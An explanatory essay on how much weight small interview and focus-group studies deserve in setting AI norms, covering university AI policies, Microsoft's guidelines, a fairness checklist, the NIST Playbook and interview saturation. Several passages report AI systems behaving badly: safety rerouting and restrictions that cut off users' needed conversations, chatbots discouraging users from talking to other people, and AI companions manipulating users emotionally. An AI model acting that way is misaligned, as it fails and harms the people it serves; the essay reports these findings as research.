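# How much weight small interview and focus-group studies should carry in setting norms for AI

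## What are small qualitative studies, and what would it mean to give them weight?

In a small qualitative study, roughly 10 to 60 people talk or write about a subject, usually in interviews or focus groups, and the researchers mainly analyse their words rather than numbers. Such studies often inform AI norms, meaning rules and recommendations on how people should build and use AI or how an AI system should behave. The people who write these norms, from legislators to university deans, therefore have to decide how much a few dozen conversations should influence what they write.

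University rules on student use of AI show the difficulty. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors about nine rules that recur in the policies of 101 American universities. When discussing the rule "Passing off AI-generated content as your own constitutes academic dishonesty", one student (S17) admitted, "I pretend that I generate everything by myself." Students reacted more calmly to a rule that makes them accountable for errors and bias in the work they hand in. Mehreen and colleagues conclude that wording can change what students do, with the language of dishonesty encouraging concealment and the language of accountability encouraging openness.

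Suppose a dean reads this study, finds the dishonesty sentence in the university's own handbook, and has to decide whether to remove it. The dean has learned that at least one student hides AI use and connects the hiding with a rule of this sort. The dean can't tell from forty interviews whether this is true of one student in fifty or one in two. Whether a new sentence would lead any students to be open about their AI use is a separate question. Much of the disagreement over small studies seems to come from failing to separate whether something happens, how common it is, and whether a given change would help.

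### How researchers make such a study

Researchers start by recruiting participants, rarely at random. Mehreen and colleagues emailed university mailing lists, received 179 sign-ups from students, and picked 20 who differed in degree level, discipline and the amount of AI use they reported. This is a purposive sample, in which researchers choose participants who are likely to be informative. It makes sense if the aim is variety, since a random 20 might have included no humanities students. But proportions within the sample mean little, because the researchers set many of them. They recruited the instructors through LinkedIn posts, direct emails and snowball sampling, in which participants refer the researchers to people they know. Researchers often stop recruiting at saturation, the point at which they judge that further interviews add nothing new.

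The interview guide is a list of topics and questions, which the interviewer can depart from to follow up on an interesting answer. Mehreen and colleagues tried theirs out on four students and two instructors. Then, in video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, they showed each participant all nine rules and asked them to choose three or four to discuss. Design choices like this affect the results. Twelve of the 20 students discussed the rule on disclosing AI use, but because they were choosing from a list, that count doesn't show how many have trouble with disclosure. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) combined a questionnaire with interviews and based its interview guide on the researchers' own hypotheses, with questions on stigma, uncertainty and fear of evaluation. Such questions keep the interviews on topic, but students may talk about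 stigma only because the interviewer asked about it.

The recordings are then transcribed, and the researchers code the transcripts. A code is a label on a passage, such as "expects a lower grade". A theme is a pattern of meaning that the analyst builds from coded passages. One theme in *Wording Matters* is that social stigma keeps students from following the rules. Two of its researchers coded separately, met to settle their disagreements, and regrouped the codes with the rest of the team. Coding practice varies a good deal between studies. In *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) produced 144 codes from interviews with 22 people about AI in radiology. One author did the coding, and a co-author reviewed two of the interviews.

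Trained readers sometimes interpret the same text differently. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, had three people code 100 Reddit posts about AI use and mental distress. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and got 0.56 for broad categories and 0.48 for fine ones. They therefore treated their codebook as a framework for analysis, not as a reliable way of classifying posts. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, would not call this a defect. They hold that qualitative research looks for insights into how people understand their own situation, not for a single objective truth, and that these insights are provisional and depend on an interpreter. That is a fair defence unless someone turns the themes into percentages.

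Last, researchers select which quotations to include. *Wording Matters* condenses thirty to forty hours of conversation into a few pages, and S17 is the only student it quotes as pretending. A reader cannot tell from the quotation whether S17 was typical or just the most candid.

A private interview suits confessions of that kind. A focus group brings several people together with a moderator, and what they say to each other is part of the data. In *Practical considerations for engaging staff in resource-constrained healthcare settings in implementation research*, a study from outside AI, the lead investigator ran six one-hour groups online, three with health-centre staff and three with researchers. Separating staff from researchers makes sense, because staff may not want to complain about research in front of the people who do it. Group discussion is good for drawing out disagreement, though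 a confident speaker can sway the others.

A citizens' jury is meant to find out what people would think if they had the time and the information, whereas an interview is meant to find out what they think now. The organisers of a jury select a small group of the public to mirror the population, and the members hear expert witnesses, deliberate for several days and then vote. By the end, the jurors know more about the subject than the public they were chosen to mirror.

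### Who writes AI norms

Ganesh and colleagues describe how several layers of AI norms fit together in radiology. Legislatures pass statutes. Regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in Britain, set the tests a device must pass before sale and issue guidance. Professional societies write practice guidelines for their specialty. Within the hospital, a committee decides which AI tools to allow and on what terms, and volunteers often do much of its work. One American radiologist's committee had followed recommendations from a medical journal article, so published research can shape a hospital's rules directly.

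Standards bodies add technical standards, which are generally voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. Universities and employers write policies for their own students and staff. Researchers propose guidelines too. *What Should I Do?* (2026) contains a set for using AI in software engineering, which the researchers asked staff at Microsoft and Pfizer to rate. AI companies write design guidelines for their products and a behaviour specification for the model itself, which sets out how the model should respond to, say, a user who mentions suicide. Researchers who run small studies can advise these companies directly. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, ends with advice to developers, including that users should be able to leave without emotional manipulation.

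These norms differ in how much evidence they need because some are harder to reverse than others. A hospital committee can reverse itself next month, while a statute may stand for decades, so the statute needs more evidence, even though the same study is equally strong evidence in both cases.

### Weight depends on the claim

Evidential weight is how far a piece of evidence should move a reasonable person's confidence in a particular claim. Bayes' rule expresses this idea arithmetically. The weight depends on the claim, so the same interviews can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another.

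Medicine has had trouble with this point. From 1999 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council used a hierarchy of evidence with systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top and case reports at the bottom. The council had designed it for judging treatments. As *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* recounts, people were soon applying it to questions that had nothing to do with treatment. The researchers behind *Matching the right study design to decision-maker questions* took the other approach and asked 29 experts, over two rounds, which study design best fits each of 28 types of question. The experts chose randomised trials for measuring benefits and qualitative designs for understanding how the people concerned see a problem. (A panel of 29 is itself a small sample, here giving advice on what ought to count as evidence.)

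For AI norms, six kinds of claim cover most of what a rule-writer needs.

The most modest claim a small study can support is that something happens at all. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions. One, whose conversation was rerouted into a safety response after they expressed a feeling, said "it feels like a punishment". Young people in another interview study, *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, complained that safety restrictions cut off conversations about self-injury that they needed to have. These accounts are nearly enough to show that safety measures sometimes alienate the people they should protect. Eom and colleagues treated participants' accounts of their own experience as authoritative and did not try to verify them. That is reasonable for feelings, but records are better evidence of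 what the software did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the chat logs of 19 people, so it has stronger proof of what the chatbots wrote despite its smaller sample.

Small studies are also good at mapping the range of views. Ganesh and colleagues asked who should check that a hospital's AI tools keep working after installation. Some participants named the individual department, others a central body such as the National Health Service or an independent third party, and one radiologist's hospital trusted the vendors because it was short of resources. A regulator who had thought of only two of these options would learn about the others. The list may be incomplete, especially since all but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to adopt technology early and have more money.

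Small studies can also help explain why people act as they do. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written testimony from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. The respondents wrote that chatbots were easy to access and that they feared being judged or burdening others. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the problem. Some had a regular therapist, so a designer who assumed that people use chatbots only because they lack professional care would be wrong about some of them. These are the reasons people remembered and reported, and people can be mistaken about their own motives.

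Small studies are weakest as evidence for prevalence claims, which are claims about how common something is. Varadarajan and colleagues used themes from the Reddit posts they had analysed to design a survey of 202 adults. In the survey, 62.4% said they used AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person, and 30.7% because they could not afford professional help. Even these percentages cover only members of an online research panel who had recent mental health problems and already used chatbots for support. The figures also depend heavily on the question. Only 3.0% called their interactions harmful often or very often, but 54.0% reported at least one behaviour that the researchers classed as facilitating harm, such as a chatbot discouraging them from talking to other people.

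Words like "most" can make an interview study seem to measure how common a view is. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) defines "most" as 55% to 74% of its 21 interviewees, or 12 to 15 people, and also gives exact counts. A guideline that later repeats "most users" will probably leave out both the definition and the counts.

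The dean's problem rests on a causal claim, that one wording makes students hide their AI use and another makes them disclose it. Every student in *Wording Matters* saw all nine rules, so the study could not compare students given different wordings. The closest it comes is student S03, who feared getting into trouble because "everyone preaches constantly not to use AI", but who also recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations. That instructor's attitude differed along with the rule, though, and the attitude alone may have made the difference. A university could test the claim by putting one wording in half of its courses and the other in the rest, then comparing how many students disclose. The interviews are a good reason to run that trial, but the dean can't predict its result from them.

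Finally, some claims are about what ought to be done. Ajmani and colleagues define a responsible AI response to a crisis as one that makes the user more ready to take a positive action, such as contacting another person, while de-escalating any harmful one. They reached this definition by interpreting the testimonies and interviews with the stages of change model, a theory of how people move from contemplating a change to acting on it. The definition is attractive, but it depends on a premise about what is good for a person in crisis, and testimony alone cannot supply that premise. Larger studies need such a premise too. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with several markers of suicide risk were less keen than others on a chatbot that hands them over to crisis services. Two companies could both read this result correctly, yet one might take it as a reason to respect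 such users' wishes and the other as a reason to insist on the handover.

### Why the number of participants does not settle the matter

Rule-writers can't decide which studies deserve weight just by setting a minimum sample size, because a single well-documented case can establish that something happens, while even thousands of cases may not show how often. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) assembles 185 reports, more than four times as many people as *Wording Matters*. The reports can't show how common harm is, because people came forward after they or someone they knew had been harmed. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of users, negative experiences were uncommon. The two findings are compatible because the researchers found their participants in such different ways.

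Adding participants does not fix a gap in recruitment either. Eom and colleagues recruited all 20 of their participants from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, and they acknowledge that this leaves out many people who quit or who suffered severe harm. Recruiting another 200 from the same communities would leave them out too.

Participants' silence on a rule is particularly weak evidence that the rule doesn't matter. Mehreen and colleagues summarise their results in a matrix of rules and effects. They list no effects for the rule against giving confidential data to AI systems, because they say participants did not find it relevant. But five students and two instructors had chosen to discuss it, and the others could each choose only three or four rules. A dean who dropped the confidentiality rule on this basis would have very little evidence for doing so.

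Several small studies don't always add up to a large one, because they may draw on the same people. Some of the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and the 185 reports came through a survey by the same organisation. Many of the participants in the chat-log study also gave interviews to the same researchers for a separate paper, so a regulator who reads all three papers may be counting some people three times.

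## How do interviews and focus groups get into AI guidelines?

A regulator who reads three papers on chatbot harm can at least look up who took part in each study, but most people who write or follow AI norms never read the studies. Findings usually reach them as a rule in a list, an item on a checklist or a line in a bibliography.

Interviews and focus groups get into AI guidelines in several ways. A public body can commission its own study, as the British data protection regulator did for its guidance on explaining AI decisions. A company can ask small groups of people what rules a chatbot should follow, as Google DeepMind did in its STELA project. More often, guideline writers cite other people's studies, done for other purposes, or draft the rules themselves and ask practitioners to try them out. Researchers also design tools with practitioners, which other organisations then use as templates.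 Microsoft's design guidelines, a checklist on fairness and a US government playbook are documented well enough to trace what happens to the evidence along the way.

### How Microsoft made its 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 rules for people who design products with AI. One is "Make clear what the system can do", and another is to make unwanted suggestions easy to dismiss. Most of the team worked at Microsoft.

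The team first collected 168 recommendations from company guidelines, press articles, academic papers and an audit of existing products, and checked the recommendations against customer reviews and bug reports. Three team members sorted them into 35 concepts. The team then dropped those it thought too vague ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not really about AI, which left 20.

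Interview studies came in at this stage. Amershi and colleagues point out that design advice often sits in the discussion section of a paper about something else. Their example is a 2016 paper by Luger and Sellen, who interviewed 14 users of voice assistants and similar software. Luger and Sellen concluded that people's differing expectations were causing problems, and proposed that designers set realistic ones. The first draft of the Microsoft list included the rule "Set appropriate expectations". Other researchers had given similar advice since the 1990s, so the 14 interviews probably weren't the only basis for the rule. But Amershi and colleagues' one-sentence summary of the study omits the number of participants, and a designer who reads only the rule can't tell whether it is based on interviews or experiments.

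This first step could show that a piece of advice was in circulation, but not that it was right, since ten authors may repeat a recommendation because they have all read the same paper. It also left a lot to the team's judgement. For example, they dropped the concept "establish that the bot is not human" as too specific. That was defensible in 2019, but it would be much harder to defend now that so many people use AI mainly through chatbots.

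Next, 11 members of the team each spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 draft rules in products they chose, 13 in all. They found few products that told users when to take control or that passed them to a human where appropriate, so they folded both rules into a broader one about doing less when the system is unsure what the user wants. They deleted the advice to "be especially conservative in the beginning" because nobody could find a product that visibly followed it. They say such advice matters when engineers build the model but is hard to observe in an interface. That is a fair reason to leave it out of interface guidelines, but the exercise is a flawed test of importance because a rule no product follows may be the one designers most need.

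### What 49 practitioners could and could not confirm

The largest test involved 49 people who worked in or studied interface design, including 11 interns from various universities. Amershi and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists at a large software company. Each participant took one feature of a product they already knew, such as route planning in a navigation app, and filled in a form in their own time. For each guideline, they recorded whether it applied to the feature and, if so, gave examples of the product following or breaking it. The 20 products came from ten categories, and the researchers aimed for two or three people per product.

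After cleaning the data, the researchers had 785 responses. In 313 of them the product followed the guideline, in 277 it broke the guideline, in 89 it fell in between, and in 106 the participant judged that the guideline didn't apply. Almost every guideline turned up in every product category. This is good evidence that products of very different kinds follow and break these guidelines, and two or three careful observers per product are enough to show that.

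(Amershi and colleagues write at one point that participants found every guideline in every category. In the next paragraph they give two exceptions: nobody found an example of the rule about doing less when in doubt in the social networks, or of the rule about updating cautiously in the activity trackers. It's a small slip, but a writer who quotes only the first sentence will get it wrong.)

The study is weaker evidence on how relevant the guidelines are. Participants had the list in front of them and knew they were supposed to find examples. They earned at least $50, and up to $20 more for screenshots of a product following or breaking a guideline, but nothing extra for answering "does not apply". The researchers also removed 73 "does not apply" answers because the participant seemed to mean only that they couldn't find an example, and counted another 20 as violations. If they had left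 the 73 in, the share of responses calling a guideline irrelevant would have been 21% (179 out of 858) instead of 14%. Their reading of the comments looks sensible, since one participant wrote that the guideline probably did apply but that they couldn't think of a way to show it. Still, a percentage that depends this much on a coding decision shouldn't carry much weight.

The most interesting disagreements were about bias. One participant thought a navigation app couldn't be biased unless its users were "biased against fastest route". Another, looking at a product in the same category, noticed that users couldn't set their own walking speed, so the app assumed everyone was healthy. A participant who typed "black" into the search bar of a photo app got pictures of herself and her niece. Participants often answered "does not apply" for the two guidelines on social matters, one on matching social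 norms and one on mitigating biases, and rated them the least clear of the 18. Amershi and colleagues conclude that a more diverse set of evaluators would catch more problems. That seems right, and it also means that a vote among these 49 people on whether the bias guideline applies would have been a bad way to decide whether to keep it.

Nearly all the participants came from one company, but the researchers argue that company values are unlikely to affect the answers because the questions concerned how clear the wording was and how well an example fitted a guideline. This is persuasive for wording, but less so for the bias guideline, where participants first had to decide what counts as a violation.

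Finally, the team rewrote nine guidelines that participants had found confusing and asked 11 experts at the same company to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for eight. The team kept the other revision too, because it made that guideline easier to tell apart from another. Five of the 11 still had some trouble distinguishing the rule about what a system can do from the rule about how well it can do it. A panel of this size is well suited to catching confusing wording, since wording that confuses five of 11 experienced designers probably needs more work.

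None of these steps tested whether people are better off with a product that follows the guidelines. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare versions of a product that differed only in whether they followed a guideline. Amershi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they acknowledge that the guidelines may not suit every kind of AI system, that fields such as surgery and finance may need their own, and that the list only begins to deal with fairness.

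The page where designers now find Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* doesn't mention those limits. It calls the guidelines "evidence-based best practices" drawn from more than 20 years of research. It links to the 2019 paper and to an account of how Microsoft validated the guidelines, but doesn't give any participant numbers itself. To explain why Microsoft wrote guidelines, it quotes one practitioner who called AI "the most ambiguous space I've ever worked in".

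"Evidence-based" is accurate if it means that the rules are recognisable and reasonably clear. "Best practices" suggests that following them leads to better products, and the 2019 tests didn't collect evidence on that. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other kinds of products. The study covered products such as music recommenders, email filters and step counters. Voice assistants, the category closest to today's chatbots, drew the most "does not apply" answers. The rules may have fit them poorly because they lack a screen, and most chatbots have one. Even so, a team building a chatbot in 2026 can't assume that the findings carry over.

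### A checklist designed with the people who would use it

In 2020 Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach published a checklist for teams that want to avoid building unfair AI systems. They designed it with 48 practitioners in a study titled *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. The checklist covers a project from the first idea onwards. Early steps include listing who will use the system and who else it will affect, and later steps include testing a prototype with a diverse range of people and breaking down the results by group.

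In co-design, participants help make the product rather than only comment on it. This is useful for a checklist because practitioners know when in a project a fairness review could change anything and which items their colleagues would tick without reading. The sessions couldn't establish whether teams that use the checklist build fairer systems. Practitioners are also not the obvious people to ask which harms matter most, since the harm usually falls on someone else.

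Four years later, three of the four researchers returned to the checklist with a new colleague. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt it to their own work. They recruited through direct emails, message boards on AI fairness and referrals from participants. They ran the study because the checklist's preamble had told users to customise it, as the makers of such tools commonly do, although little was known about who would do the customising or how.

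The researchers found that adapting the checklist takes separate work, much of it social and organisational, which employers neither plan for nor give credit for. This work can help a team agree on what it means by fairness, but it also starts arguments about who owns the process and whose values count. Thirteen people in a range of roles and organisations are enough to show that this hidden work exists. But only three of them had used this particular checklist before, so the study is better evidence of what adapting it involves than of how teams that adopted it have fared. It also can't show how many teams use the checklist without adapting it.

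Reusing one dataset's documentation for another can leave out crucial information. Madaio and colleagues recount a case from another paper in which a team filled in a documentation template for one dataset, then modified that version for a second dataset that looked similar. The first version lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset, so the second version lacked them too.

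### What the NIST Playbook cites

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, along with a Playbook of suggestions for putting it into practice. The Playbook has four parts. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *Map* covers a system's setting and likely effects, *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers what to do about the risks. A typical entry in each part has a short explanation, suggested actions and references.

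According to NIST, the suggestions draw on "best practices and research insights". The reference lists run to several hundred items, counting repeats, and most are technical papers, essays, standards and guidance from other public bodies. Small qualitative studies are rare, but at least five of the works cited rest on interviews or design sessions with a few dozen people. One is the 2020 checklist study. In *REAL ML* (2022), Smith, Amershi and colleagues developed exercises to help machine-learning researchers recognise and describe the limitations of their own work. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on interviews with people who build prediction tools for public bodies. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with industry staff who work on responsible AI. In *Seamful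 XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues had practitioners and users think through where an AI system might break down and what users would need to know about it.

| Study | Participants | Subject of the Playbook entries that list it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist study (2020) | 48 | Understanding the context of use (*Map*) |
| Smith and colleagues | 30 | Understanding the context of use (*Map*); keeping deployed systems useful (*Manage*) |
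| Veale and colleagues | 27 | Proficiency of operators and practitioners (*Map*) |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Human oversight (*Map*) |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 43 | Safety-minded culture (*Govern*); likelihood and size of impacts (*Map*); security and resilience (*Measure*) |

NIST's Playbook lists suggested actions and references separately, without showing which study supports which action. For instance, the entry on proficiency suggests that organisations develop training materials and certification procedures for people who operate AI systems. Veale and colleagues' 27 interviews with public-sector practitioners about the difficulty of building fairness and accountability into their work are relevant background, but we can't tell whether they influenced any part of the entry.

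Some of the placements are odd. The checklist study appears under a sub-heading about documenting the limitations of machine learning, although its subject is fairness in organisations. *Seamful XAI* is about explaining AI systems to users, yet NIST lists it under security and in the entry on how likely and how serious each impact of a system is. Design sessions with 43 people can help a team think of failures it would otherwise have missed, but the team can't use them to estimate how likely those failures are.

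The way references get into the Playbook may be part of the explanation. In 2022 NIST invited outsiders to suggest resources that met its criteria for inclusion, and said it would review suggestions twice a year. A study can therefore enter a government document because a reader sent it in. That's fine for a reading list, but it makes a citation in the Playbook weak evidence that NIST has examined a study and found it sound.

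All this may change, since NIST is currently revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

### Whether the caveats survive

The fairness checklist is the easiest case to trace from start to finish. Its makers told users to adapt it. NIST lists it in two entries, one in *Map* on engaging with the people a system affects and one in *Measure* on fairness and bias, with little more than a title and a link each time. Neither entry mentions that the checklist needs adapting, that it came out of sessions with 48 practitioners, or that those sessions didn't test its effect on fairness.

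In NIST's defence, this is how bibliographies work, and a reader who follows the link can see the preamble. NIST also gives the advice to adapt, though in more general terms. In the fairness entry, it tells organisations to fit their fairness metrics to the specific context of use, and it describes the whole Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". A careful reader would probably customise the checklist anyway.

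The information about where the checklist came from has no such substitute. An organisation that uses only the Playbook can't tell that practitioners, rather than people harmed by unfair systems, helped decide what went on the checklist. NIST may also have taken some of the Playbook's content from the checklist. The checklist includes harms of allocation, quality of service and stereotyping, among others, and the first suggested action in the fairness entry names the same three. These categories were common in the field, so the overlap doesn't prove that NIST took them from the checklist, and nothing in the entry shows whether it did.

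Guidelines that cite a study don't necessarily add later evidence either. *Map* and *Measure* both cite *Seamful XAI*, which appeared in the same 2024 journal issue as the follow-up study of the checklist, so NIST was still adding references at that point. Neither part cites the follow-up, although it is the more useful paper for anyone about to use the checklist.

Microsoft's page for its guidelines is arguably worse, even though the company was describing its own research. Both Microsoft and NIST left out the caveats, but NIST made no claim about how good the checklist is. Microsoft added the words "best practices", which a busy designer may well take as a reason not to look further.

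### Guidelines that call for more interviews

Besides drawing on existing small studies, AI guidelines include recommendations that organisations carry out new ones. In the *Map* section of its Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations regularly "conduct qualitative interviews with end user(s)" to check expectations and design plans, but it doesn't say how many. Other sections are more demanding. In *Measure*, NIST asks for evaluations with human subjects who are representative of the relevant population, and says that feedback sessions should control for the biases of both interviewer and user. It treats qualitative work as an addition to quantitative baselines. In *Govern*, NIST recommends leaving such work to staff trained in qualitative methods and warns against "participation washing", which is consultation for the sake of appearances.

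These requirements are sensible, and stricter than any guidance in the Playbook about the studies in its own reference lists. The difference is partly justified, because a company that interviews its users is about to act on what they say, while NIST is mostly pointing to further reading. But if interviewer bias matters when a hospital asks its nurses about a new AI tool, it also matters in published research that shapes the guidance the hospital follows.

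In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed why 56 guidance documents recommend involving the people an AI system affects. The reasons included anticipating risks, giving those people more power and strengthening public oversight. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. They found that companies did involve stakeholders, but mainly for commercial reasons such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. They concluded that existing practice largely fails to serve the goals in the guidance.

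This finding shows a weakness in the advice to interview end users. A company can fully follow that advice by asking paying customers which features they want, without ever speaking to the people whose loan applications or medical scans the system will assess.

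## When have researchers interviewed enough people?

NIST advises interviewing end users but doesn't say how many. Researchers often defend a sample size by saying they reached saturation. A team that reports saturation after 15 interviews about a chatbot means that a sixteenth user would probably have repeated what the others said. Researchers can reach saturation long before they meet anyone with a rare problem, which is the main reason a regulator would be wrong to assume that the paper lists every problem worth knowing about.

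### How saturation became a reason to stop

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea of saturation in 1967 as part of grounded theory, a method of building a theory from interviews and observations while still collecting them. Researchers who use the method analyse what they have, then choose new participants who could change the theory. Suppose a researcher had interviewed a few students who hide their use of AI, and suspected that they hide it because they fear punishment. The researcher might next interview students whose instructors encourage AI use. If some of these students hid it too, the theory would need another reason for the hiding. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, explain that a grounded theorist seeks out extreme variations of each concept, and reaches saturation only after working all the main variations into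 the theory.

Most interview studies aren't grounded theory, but researchers in many fields have borrowed the term "saturation" from it. In *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, Hennink and Kaiser (2022) describe this wider use as mainly a way to judge whether a sample is large enough. It doesn't require researchers to look for people who might not fit the findings. A team that interviews 15 computer science students at one university will soon hear the same answers repeated, partly because the students have so much in common.

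By 2006, Guest and colleagues report, many health journals required authors to justify their samples by saturation. Braun and Clarke note in *To saturate or not to saturate?* that a widely used checklist for interview and focus-group papers includes a question about whether the authors discussed data saturation. They also hear from researchers who claim saturation in print because reviewers and editors asked for it. A paper may therefore mention saturation more because of the journal's requirements than because of anything that happened in the interviews.

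### What the tests found

Guest and colleagues searched 24 textbooks and seven databases for advice on sample size. They found only seven sources that gave numbers, and five of those gave no evidence for them. So they used 60 interviews of their own to test how many were enough. They had asked sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria how accurately people answer researchers' questions on sexual behaviour. Every woman got the same questions in the same order. The team analysed the transcripts in batches of six and counted the new codes in each batch. The first six interviews produced 80 of the 109 codes the team eventually used for Ghana, and the first 12 produced 100, or 92%. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more. Guest and colleagues concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by the twelfth interview.

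Other researchers have since repeated that number, often without its conditions. Guest and colleagues wrote that their findings would not apply to unstructured, exploratory interviews, where new questions keep bringing new answers. Braun and Clarke quote a study that used 12 as the minimum sample for saturation, although it analysed online health videos rather than interviews. Another paper cited Braun and Clarke for a minimum of 12 interviews, which they had never recommended.

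A less famous result from the same test matters more for AI norms. Guest and colleagues sorted the codes by how many of the 60 women had raised each idea. Of the 36 most common codes, 35 had appeared by the twelfth interview. Only 32 of the 39 least common had, so the first 12 interviews missed 18% of them. That gap matters little to someone who wants to know what people usually say, but a regulator looking for harms could miss a dangerous one if it is among the seven missing codes.

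Researchers can also hear about an issue without understanding it. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, analysed 25 interviews about what keeps patients in HIV care. After nine interviews they had 91% of their codes. They then traced individual codes through the transcripts to find the last interview that added a new aspect to each. Concrete codes gained nothing new after the ninth interview, while abstract codes took 16 to 24 interviews to reach that point. Braun and Clarke note that some of the rarer abstract codes never reached it.

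The same pattern could appear in a study of people who turn to chatbots in a crisis. Nine interviews might be enough to learn that these people fear judgement, but the researchers might need 20 to learn whether they fear it from doctors, parents or employers. A company rewriting its chatbot's crisis responses needs to know whose judgement they fear.

By 2020 enough researchers had run such tests for Hennink and Kaiser to review 23 articles, 17 using real data and six using statistical models. Leaving out a few outliers, the studies with real data reached saturation at 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13, or at 4 to 8 focus groups. Of the 22 datasets they compared, 18 came from fairly uniform groups, such as patients with one disease, and nearly all the articles were about health. Hennink and Kaiser warn against applying the numbers confidently to more varied samples or broader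 questions.

The agreement between the tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because each one compares the early interviews with the codes from the whole dataset. A problem that nobody in the dataset mentioned therefore doesn't count as missing, and a test on 15 interviews can't show that 40 were needed. One team in the review put saturation at 11 interviews out of 15, and another at 8 out of 12. In a study of 14 doctors by Francis and colleagues, the saturation point was the last interview. Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, add that the interviews with doctors had not met the Francis team's own criterion for stopping.

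Larger datasets give better evidence of how many interviews are enough. In a set of 132 interviews from four countries, Hagaman and Wutich needed 16 or fewer to find the common themes at one site, but 20 to 40 to find themes that ran across countries. A company that wants one behaviour specification for users all over the world may therefore need more interviews than a study of a single site would.

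The saturation point also depends on how finely the researchers code. An analyst who files every privacy worry under one code will stop finding new codes sooner than an analyst who separates worries about employers, hackers and the police. According to *Exploring the parameters of "it depends"*, from the research organisation FHI 360, a study may never reach saturation if it has a complex topic, a very mixed sample, an unstructured interview guide and finely divided codes, and aims to capture a wide range of views. A study of what the public wants from AI could easily have all these features.

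### The chance of hearing about a rare problem

A short calculation gives a better sense of what a small sample can miss. Suppose that a share p of users would mention a certain problem in an interview, and that researchers pick n users at random. Each user has a probability of 1 − p of not mentioning it. The probability that nobody mentions it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one person does is

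1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of users would mention a problem, the chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen interviewees mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. With 30 interviewees, the chance is 96%. If only 1% of users would mention the problem, the chance with 30 interviewees is 26%.

| Share of users who would mention the problem | 12 interviews | 30 interviews | 60 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
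| 10% | 72% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 46% | 79% | 95% |
| 1% | 11% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how many people they need. Sim and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a 95% chance of hearing a theme at least once. If 15% of the population would express it, 19 participants are enough. If the true figure is 10%, the researcher needs 29. By the same formula, a theme that 1% would express requires 299 participants, and one that 0.1% would express requires nearly 3,000.

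A small interview study can easily miss rare, severe harms. If a chatbot had 100 million users and seriously harmed one in 1,000, it would harm 100,000 people. Researchers who interviewed 30 of its users at random would have about a 3% chance of meeting at least one person it had harmed. The real chance is probably lower, because people in serious trouble are less likely to answer a recruitment email. Someone in the middle of a delusion may also not describe it as a problem.

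Stopping rules don't help much. Francis and colleagues proposed that researchers do ten interviews and then stop once three in a row add nothing new. If a problem affects 1% of users, there is an 88% chance that none of the first 13 people interviewed is affected. The rule works better when there are many rare problems, because something new keeps turning up. But even with 50 problems that each affect 1% of users, there is about a one-in-four chance that interviews 11 to 13 add nothing new, and the researchers would declare saturation after hearing of roughly five of the 50.

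Hearing a theme once may not be enough. Hagaman and Wutich wanted to hear it three times, which they considered the minimum for understanding and defining it. If 10% of people would raise a theme, the chance that at least three of 30 random participants raise it is 59%, compared with 96% for at least one. With 12 participants, the chance of at least three is 11%.

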